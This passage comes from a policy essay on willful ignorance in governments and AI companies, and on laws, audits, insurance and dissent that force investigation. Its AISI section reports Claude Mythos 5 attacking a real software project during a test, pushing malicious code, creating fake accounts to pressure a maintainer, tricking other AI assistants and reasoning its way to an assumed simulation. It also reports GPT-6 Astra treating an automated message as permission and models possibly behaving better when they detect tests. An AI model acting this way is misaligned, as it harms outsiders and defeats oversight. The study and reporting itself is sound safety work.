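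In October 2025 the nonprofit Climate Central revived the database under Adam Smith, the scientist who had run it at NOAA. Two scientific societies also invited papers on the subjects the national assessment would have covered. Outsiders can continue an inquiry that a government has stopped if they have the data, money and people. They can't easily replace the assessment's official standing, which had made it useful to city planners and awkward for an administration that wanted to do less about climate change.

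### Delaying a British warning about ecosystems

The British government assessed how the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten national security. It planned to publish the assessment in October 2025, but British newspapers reported that the prime minister's office had blocked publication because the findings were too negative. The environmental group Green Alliance then requested it under freedom of information law, and the government published a shortened version in January 2026.

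According to the published version, every ecosystem it classes as critical to Britain is on a path to collapse, and there is a realistic possibility that some, including coral reefs in Southeast Asia and the northern forests, will begin to collapse from 2030. The assessment predicts that the results will include food shortages, migration and conflict over resources. A government spokesperson said on its release that understanding these threats was crucial to meeting them, but that reason for commissioning the assessment does not justify delaying it.

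Officials sometimes have good reasons to hold back an intelligence assessment, such as protecting sources or avoiding offense to an ally. Those reasons could explain the cuts. They explain the three-month delay less well, unless the government needed that time to make the cuts, and it didn't say it did. If the newspapers were right, the government had asked the question and received an answer, which it temporarily concealed from the public.

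### An incident in the state's own laboratory

Britain has been much more willing to look for dangers from AI. Its AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department, has tested models from several developers since 2024, mostly with the developers' voluntary cooperation. It publishes many of its results.

One of those results concerned AISI's own failure. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on July 28, 2026, during a test of hacking ability. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, unlike in the tests where a setup mistake had let Anthropic's models get online. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but it attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it, and tried to trick other people's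 AI coding assistants. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of the 43 test runs.

AISI published an account of the incident a week after detecting it and a longer investigation in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model had been relying on just before the attack. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The researchers then let the model continue in a simulation, or asked it directly about its target.

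After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI assistant as a sign that the maintainer was himself an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Random mistakes would sometimes have favored the conclusion that he was real. Mythos 5 also made these arguments more often than less capable models from the same developer, so a general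 lack of ability doesn't explain them.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios in which a hacking task was going badly and the model could make progress by attacking an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
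| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The researchers can't tell whether Anthropic's newer models had low rates because they are better behaved or because they are better at noticing when someone is checking. Those models were much more likely to recognize that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem, because it might behave better if it thought the target was real. In 89 percent of its runs, it correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) had already found that the model often asked for permission to attack and then treated an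 automated message as authorization.

The study also shows how much a state tester relies on information from the company it is testing. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 too heavily for completing tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### A test that lasted less than a day

AISI's December result concerned what models can do rather than what they are inclined to do. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks had contained a weakness for the models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero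 Energy* (2026) explains that nobody deliberately put one in Zero Energy.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

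These figures overstate what a criminal could do with the public versions, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But the same conditions didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol, so the newer models' success still reflects a large improvement. It supports OpenAI's judgment that both models have reached what the company calls the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

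AISI, a state institute, tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, shortly before the model's release. It looked for bad news and published what it found, even though the results suggested that its hardest test was already too easy. The results also show that a government can't test AI once and then rely on the answer. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it might have concluded that a well-defended network was safe.

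### Washington and Brussels

AISI's American counterpart was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that for too long, people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department made the center the industry's main government contact for testing. The center was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. This remit gave it no power to demand a model or stop a release.

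The new name and Lutnick's remarks suggest less interest in safety, but the center's listed duties still covered some of the gravest dangers. The center has also kept testing models. AISI's list of publications includes a joint evaluation in July 2026 of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. In late 2024, before the change of administration, the two institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

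In February 2026, Time magazine reported that the United States had declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, although it had backed the first. The report reviews the evidence on AI risks, and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 countries. According to Bengio, American officials commented on drafts before declining, so they had access to the evidence even though they didn't endorse the report. The Commerce Department didn't answer Time's request for an explanation. The refusal could reflect disagreement with the findings, dislike of international bodies or reluctance to support anything that might justify regulation.

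The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October, according to Euronews, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that this kind of testing falls outside the Commission's authority because the Act exempts research.

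The Commission asked about the incidents after the companies had disclosed them, so its powers had not uncovered them. If it punishes companies mainly for what they report, others may look less carefully for incidents. Polinsky and Shavell similarly found that compulsory disclosure can discourage testing. The Commission could reduce this effect by also questioning developers that have reported nothing.

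### A hundred news articles about industry influence

Governments may also fail to look because the industry has persuaded them that they don't need to. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies can bend regulation toward their own interests, including lobbying, hiring former officials, paying for research and playing down risks. The researchers searched for these in 100 news articles: 25 they had collected themselves and 75 from Reuters, published around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act.

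The articles contained 249 instances. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common justification for weaker rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers had collected but in only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 percent of the first set and 5 percent of the second. The researchers had shared the first set because it concerned industry influence, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary coverage. But neither set can include lobbying that no journalist discovers.

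Recognizing influence also took a lot of judgment. Two people read each article independently, and they listed exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44 and on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any instance they couldn't agree on. This made the process more careful, but other readers might have produced a different list.

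Another problem is that the list counts a government as captured when it repeats the industry's position or ignores other positions. In a news story, an official who independently concluded that strict rules would slow useful research could look the same as one who took the idea from a lobbyist. Birhane and colleagues say that their study can't show whether any of these practices affected regulation. The study shows that journalists frequently report conduct that could affect it, but it doesn't show that any government failed to investigate a danger because a company wanted it to.

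### Weighing the explanations

Motivated avoidance best fits cases where a government's stated reason doesn't account for its actions. Britain's claim that the effects of nuclear war are well known might explain abstaining, but not trying to turn its allies against the panel. The US government could have reviewed the scope of its climate assessment without dismissing the authors. In both cases, as with the delayed ecosystem assessment, the government already had a good deal of evidence but avoided an authoritative public statement that could oblige it to act.

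Britain opposed the nuclear panel and delayed the ecosystem assessment, yet it built one of the world's most active AI testers, so it is hard to attribute a single attitude toward bad news to the whole state. The difference may depend on who has to respond to the findings. Findings about nuclear war challenge Britain's own weapons policy, and acting on findings about ecosystems requires public spending, while most of the models AISI tests belong to American companies. AISI's reports on its own incident fit this explanation less well, since they embarrassed the government that published them.

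Honest disagreement over priorities is a serious alternative explanation for the American cases. An official can believe that the danger from AI is uncertain and that falling behind China would be worse. Someone who sincerely believes this should still want information about the danger if it is easy to get, because it would help show which risk is greater. Refusing an inexpensive test that commits nobody to anything would therefore be evidence that the belief is insincere. Refusing to endorse a report is much weaker evidence, because an endorsement can have political consequences even when the official already knows everything in the report.

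When a government keeps its findings secret, outsiders can easily assume it has none. The American center leads only unclassified evaluations, and intelligence agencies may run others that outsiders never hear about. But a classified inquiry isn't necessarily a good one, and secrecy keeps outside experts from correcting it. Analysts who exaggerated the evidence about Iraqi weapons worked largely in secret.

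Dependence on industry probably explains more of governments' ignorance about AI than about the other dangers. Governments designed and tested nuclear weapons themselves, and NOAA could collect its own data, but AISI needs developers to supply their models, turn off the safeguards and describe the training. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without AISI's usual advance test showed that a company can withhold a model from a government that wants to test it. The British government was ignorant in that case because it lacked the power to find out, unless it had chosen not to seek that power.

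Lack of expertise is a weak explanation for any gaps in what Britain knows, since its AI institute, AISI, had more than 30 researchers by May 2024 and now designs tests that challenge most models. But even AISI underestimated how quickly models would compromise its hardest test network, and it lost control of a model during its own test. A government with no such institute might not know which questions to ask. This ignorance is honest at first, but it becomes harder to excuse if officials suspect a serious danger and repeatedly turn down money to hire people who could investigate it.

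## Rules and practices that make institutions find out

Government experts, however numerous, will learn little about dangers that companies have never investigated. Many safety laws discourage companies from investigating because they apply only to what a company already knows, much as liability rules rewarded the solvent maker for skipping its test. The doctrine of willful blindness applies only to people who already thought the danger probable. An information-forcing rule requires an institution to look for hazards, whether or not anyone suspects them.

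### Two laws on chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of its chemicals presents a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties after the EPA accused it of withholding what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The evidence included a 1981 test showing that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. This reporting duty does not require companies to look for risks, so a company that had never tested its workers would have had no such result to report.

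The EPA could also order tests, but under the original law it usually had to show first that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without tests. Congress relaxed this requirement in 2016.

Under the European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year generally can't sell it in the EU until it has registered the substance and supplied safety data. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. In the United States in 1984, companies often sold chemicals widely without such data, but under REACH a company that lacks them can lose its European market. Companies registering the same substance must also share data and costs, so they have less reason to wait for a competitor to pay for the tests.

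REACH doesn't guarantee good data. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported in 2018 that about a third of the registrations it checked for high-volume chemicals fell short of the requirements. The required tests also cover only the dangers regulators have thought of.

### What AI laws require developers to find out

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 is the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025). New York rewrote its RAISE Act through *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), and Illinois's SB 315 is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The laws' main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All three set a fairly low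 threshold for a catastrophic risk, which can be a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident.

| Rule | What a developer must find out | What starts the clock for reporting an incident | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Mostly what its own published framework promises | Discovering the incident | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
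| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mostly what its own framework promises | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Mostly what its own framework promises, with a yearly audit | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
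| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Large-scale risks from its most capable models | Learning of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord, signed September 2026 | What its internal controls and auditors cover | No legal duty to report | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | None, because it is voluntary |

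The states let each developer decide most of what it will investigate. It must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. A test therefore becomes compulsory once the developer promises it, which gives developers a reason to promise fewer tests. Developers must also send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize, though its framework may require one.

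Some incident-reporting laws guard against self-deception but may not guard against willful ignorance. California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a manager who explains away the signs could argue that she never discovered one. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer has learned enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so explaining the facts away is no defense. But neither trigger clearly covers facts that nobody has read. Anthropic held transcripts of break-ins for about three months before looking at them in July, and these laws would probably have treated it as learning the facts only then.

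The laws probably wouldn't have covered those break-ins anyway. A reportable incident generally has to cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or involve a model deceiving its own developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-ins. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach". Leaving out near misses is a serious omission, because they are the only way to study a catastrophe that has never happened.

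All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exception therefore won't protect a company if a self-deceived executive sincerely calls a model safe without a reasonable basis.

The EU's AI Act is closest to REACH. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce any large-scale risks. They have this duty even if they suspect nothing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act's fines are also much larger. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine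 is about 11 days of revenue, while the maximum state fine for a first violation is about 26 minutes.

### Auditors that companies choose

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York dropped audits and whistleblower protections from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

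The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, and assesses its internal controls. A developer whose framework overlooks a danger could pass every year, because the audit doesn't test whether the model is dangerous. But the auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any important departure from the rules, so the audit could reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised.

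The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the audit's results. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgment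 about an AI company's controls, but a state could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way.

The White House accord also relies on auditors. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia that combines internal controls with internal audits, external audits and board oversight. The companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). If they hire auditors before the control standards are settled, they may be able to influence what the auditors check. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. Unless it does, a company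 that objects to its auditor's scrutiny can withdraw without breaking the law.

### When a finding becomes evidence in court

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape SB 53, argues that it costs companies relatively little to share information they already have. That is a good reason to require disclosure, but requiring companies to share what they already know can do little about a danger that nobody has investigated.

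Mandatory disclosure can make a company combine what its employees know. Diamantis, Sun and Nithyanand argue in *Information About Data* that companies often don't know how they handle their own customers' data, because each department has only part of the information. If the law made someone sign an accurate public account of how the company handles that data, she would have to ask the other departments.

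Required disclosures in other fields have often been uninformative. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports by US public companies and found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024. A mention may be only a standard paragraph that a lawyer added. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) studied more than 7,800 AI-related filings that companies made between regular reports and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. They propose a dedicated item for AI incidents, which would at least make incidents harder to omit.

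Anything a company publishes can help its opponents in court. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) warns that plaintiffs and regulators could compare a company's required disclosures with its other public claims. This risk discourages lying but may also encourage vague frameworks and shallow tests. The state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, which reduces embarrassment but doesn't necessarily keep the facts out of a lawsuit.

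A limited amnesty can get companies to release information they are afraid to disclose. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced, fixed penalties, capped at $1 million per company, to companies that handed over chemical studies they should already have reported. It received more than 10,000 documents, which shows that the offer worked and how poorly companies had complied with the original requirement. An amnesty can't produce studies that nobody ran, and if companies expect another one, they have less reason to report on time.

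### Seven policy options

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of policy that could prevent developers from suppressing or distorting evidence of risk. Each addresses a different cause of ignorance and could backfire.

| Policy option | What it could prevent | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Improve scientific oversight | Studies too weak or narrow to find the danger | Approved methods may miss new dangers |
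| Change liability and immunity rules | Avoiding tests because knowledge increases liability | Immunity may protect careless companies |
| Give risk assessment to outsiders | Explaining away unwelcome results | The outsiders may depend on the company for access and fees |
| Limit confidentiality | Concealment | Employees may stop putting doubts in writing |
| Protect people who report risks | Silence and retaliation | Weak reports may bury the important ones |
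| Expand legal privileges | Avoiding candid studies that plaintiffs could use | Companies may hide damaging findings behind the privilege |
| Require experiments | Strategic non-investigation | Companies may run the required tests and no others |

Requiring experiments is the most direct answer to strategic non-investigation, because the requirement applies even when no one has a suspicion or an existing document to act on. But a regulator has to decide which experiments to require, and tests can become outdated quickly. A new model beat AISI's hardest hacking test in less than a day. The regulator would therefore need its own testers and the power to change the list of required experiments quickly.

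Limiting confidentiality conflicts with expanding privileges. No privilege protected the studies by Meta's researchers, so lawyers worried about how the studies would look in court. But a broad privilege might have let Meta keep the lawyers' messages secret. A narrower privilege could stop private plaintiffs from using a safety study but require the company to give it to a regulator. Victims could still use other evidence to prove their case.

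American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A developer that had a near miss could receive the same kind of protection if it reported the near miss promptly and stopped the dangerous activity.

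### Better records and compulsory insurance

Kierans and colleagues want developers to document how they manage risk, including their reasons for any trade-off between safety and other goals. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, which found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. TEPCO's managers would have found it harder to leave the question of the tsunami estimate unresolved if they had had to record why they were waiting for a second opinion, when they would decide and how they would protect the plant in the meantime.

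The proposal relies partly on existing negligence law. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court found tugboats at fault for lacking working radio receivers, which would have warned them of the storm that sank the barges they were towing. Most tugboats had none, but the court decided that a whole industry can be negligent in failing to find out. That principle helps with a weakness in Diamantis's test of corporate knowledge, which compares a company with others that may be equally ignorant.

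Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation also reduces a responsible company's liability, and cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security. This may be true of precautions that a company knows it has taken. But before a company investigates a hazard, it doesn't know whether a record of the findings would help or hurt it in court, so it may document its routine checks in detail but discuss its serious doubts only in conversation.

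Compulsory insurance would help when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, because testing a product would then cost the company less than insuring an untested one. An insurer could also inspect the company or refuse to cover it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which insurers reduced harm and others in which they failed. Some insurers have funded safety research and audited their customers. Others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Trout recommends a narrow requirement that the largest AI developers insure against catastrophes, preferably with one specialized insurer that they own jointly. Developers could not insure themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully,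 though he is frank about how insurance can fail.

A jointly owned insurer would give developers a reason to inspect one another, because each would help pay for the others' accidents. It would also make each developer's fortunes depend more on the others, which in Bénabou's model can make denial contagious. The insurer would need inspectors whose pay and careers didn't depend on its members.

No insurer could cover the largest risks. US law caps nuclear operators' liability for one accident at roughly $16 billion, about the size of their combined insurance fund. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 23.4 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Insurance could encourage developers to test for the risk of moderate disasters, and those tests might reveal worse dangers too. But it can't make a company pay for human extinction, so a rule against that risk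 has to work before anything goes wrong.

### Employees who report a danger

An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a June 2024 open letter in which a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. California and Illinois now protect certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's AI law. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors at least every quarter, except that a director accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive that report. These rules make it harder for a warning to get lost before it reaches senior leaders, as the O-ring analysis did at NASA.

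The protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the danger may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. It also works better against concealment than against ignorance. If a company cancels a test meant to show whether a specific danger exists, an employee may have no reasonable grounds to believe that it does. She has a clearer case if the company's framework promised the test, since cancelling it may violate the law.

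Studies of fraud suggest that employees are an important source of information. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases at large US companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, and auditors exposed 10 percent. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, pushed out or given different duties. In health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The AI laws don't offer whistleblowers a reward of this kind.

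Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. The reports may not have caused the difference, since employees may trust hotlines more at better-run companies. Either way, a director shouldn't take a lack of reports as good news. None of this research measures whether whistleblowers prevent catastrophes, which are too rare for a similar comparison.

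### Umpires and opponents

Galeotti thinks a group that might deceive itself should commit in advance to letting an impartial referee check its reasoning. The referee must not share the group's hopes or depend on its leader for her career. She could be an appointed devil's advocate within the team or belong to an independent body. Committing early also makes sense in Bénabou's model, where people want to protect dissenters before bad news arrives but may punish them afterward.

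Moore argues in *Reality check* that independent overseers and devil's advocates work quite differently. An overseer is supposed to have no side, while a devil's advocate takes one. Moore's doubts about impartial observers apply to the overseer. Climate scientists overseeing a government, for example, might not care about pleasing it, but critics could still object to the values they brought from their training.

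Moore favors including people with opposite wishes, because each will look for facts that the others leave out. He draws on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people search for evidence on their own side when they make an argument, but are better at telling good arguments from bad when they judge someone else's. Moore warns against procedures that aim for consensus, because they make it easier to push a minority aside. He admits that secrecy and lack of time can make his solution impractical, and that it needs leaders who tolerate disagreement.

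Experiments give Moore some support. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, had 201 employees and managers make a business decision in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one sincerely disagreed. Some groups also used an assigned devil's advocate. When the groups chose what else to read, sincere disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop them from favoring information that supported their first choice.

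Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* that a sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of three kinds of appointed advocate. People may not take an objection seriously if they know that someone has been told to make it. But an appointed advocate can be better than none. Schwenk's (1990) meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that people made better decisions when someone criticized an expert's advice than when they received the advice alone.

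These experiments used short tasks in which nobody's career was at stake, so they don't rule out Galeotti's worry that advisers will try to please a leader. A company can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, but it can ask employees for their private views before a meeting and then invite someone who already disagrees. It can also have a competitor test its work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, so people with a reason to find faults examined each company's work. Rivals may still be lenient if both expect to be tested again, or if a scandal would hurt the whole industry.

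Sincere dissent isn't enough without someone with the authority to act on it. Roger Boisjoly had evidence against launching Challenger, but the decision was made by managers who wanted to please NASA. Opponents are better at finding neglected evidence, and an independent decision-maker is better placed to decide what to do about it. Courts use both, in the form of opposing lawyers and an impartial judge. An AI developer could assign one team to show that a model is dangerous and have a board committee, whose members get no bonus for the release, decide whether the team's concerns have been adequately answered.

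### Fixing the criteria in advance

An independent reviewer needs a standard set in advance, because a company that sets it after seeing the results can choose one that the results meet. NASA accepted more O-ring damage each time more damage appeared. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to specific safeguards for each one and prepare to pause if those safeguards aren't ready.

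Medical research offers some evidence that registering a trial's main measure in advance matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that measure in advance. The later treatments may have been less promising, but the size of the drop suggests that some of the earlier researchers had chosen their measure after seeing what worked.

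METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for future updates among the features that AI developers' published policies share. Such updates are sensible when the technology changes so fast, but the state laws let a developer loosen its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer that dislikes a test result could therefore change the threshold before publishing an explanation.

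A regulator could prevent this by letting a developer tighten its criteria at any time but loosen them only for models it hasn't begun to test. The developer should also have to say in advance what it will do if a test is inconclusive. Before the Challenger launch, nobody at Thiokol had decided in advance that they should wait if they were in doubt.
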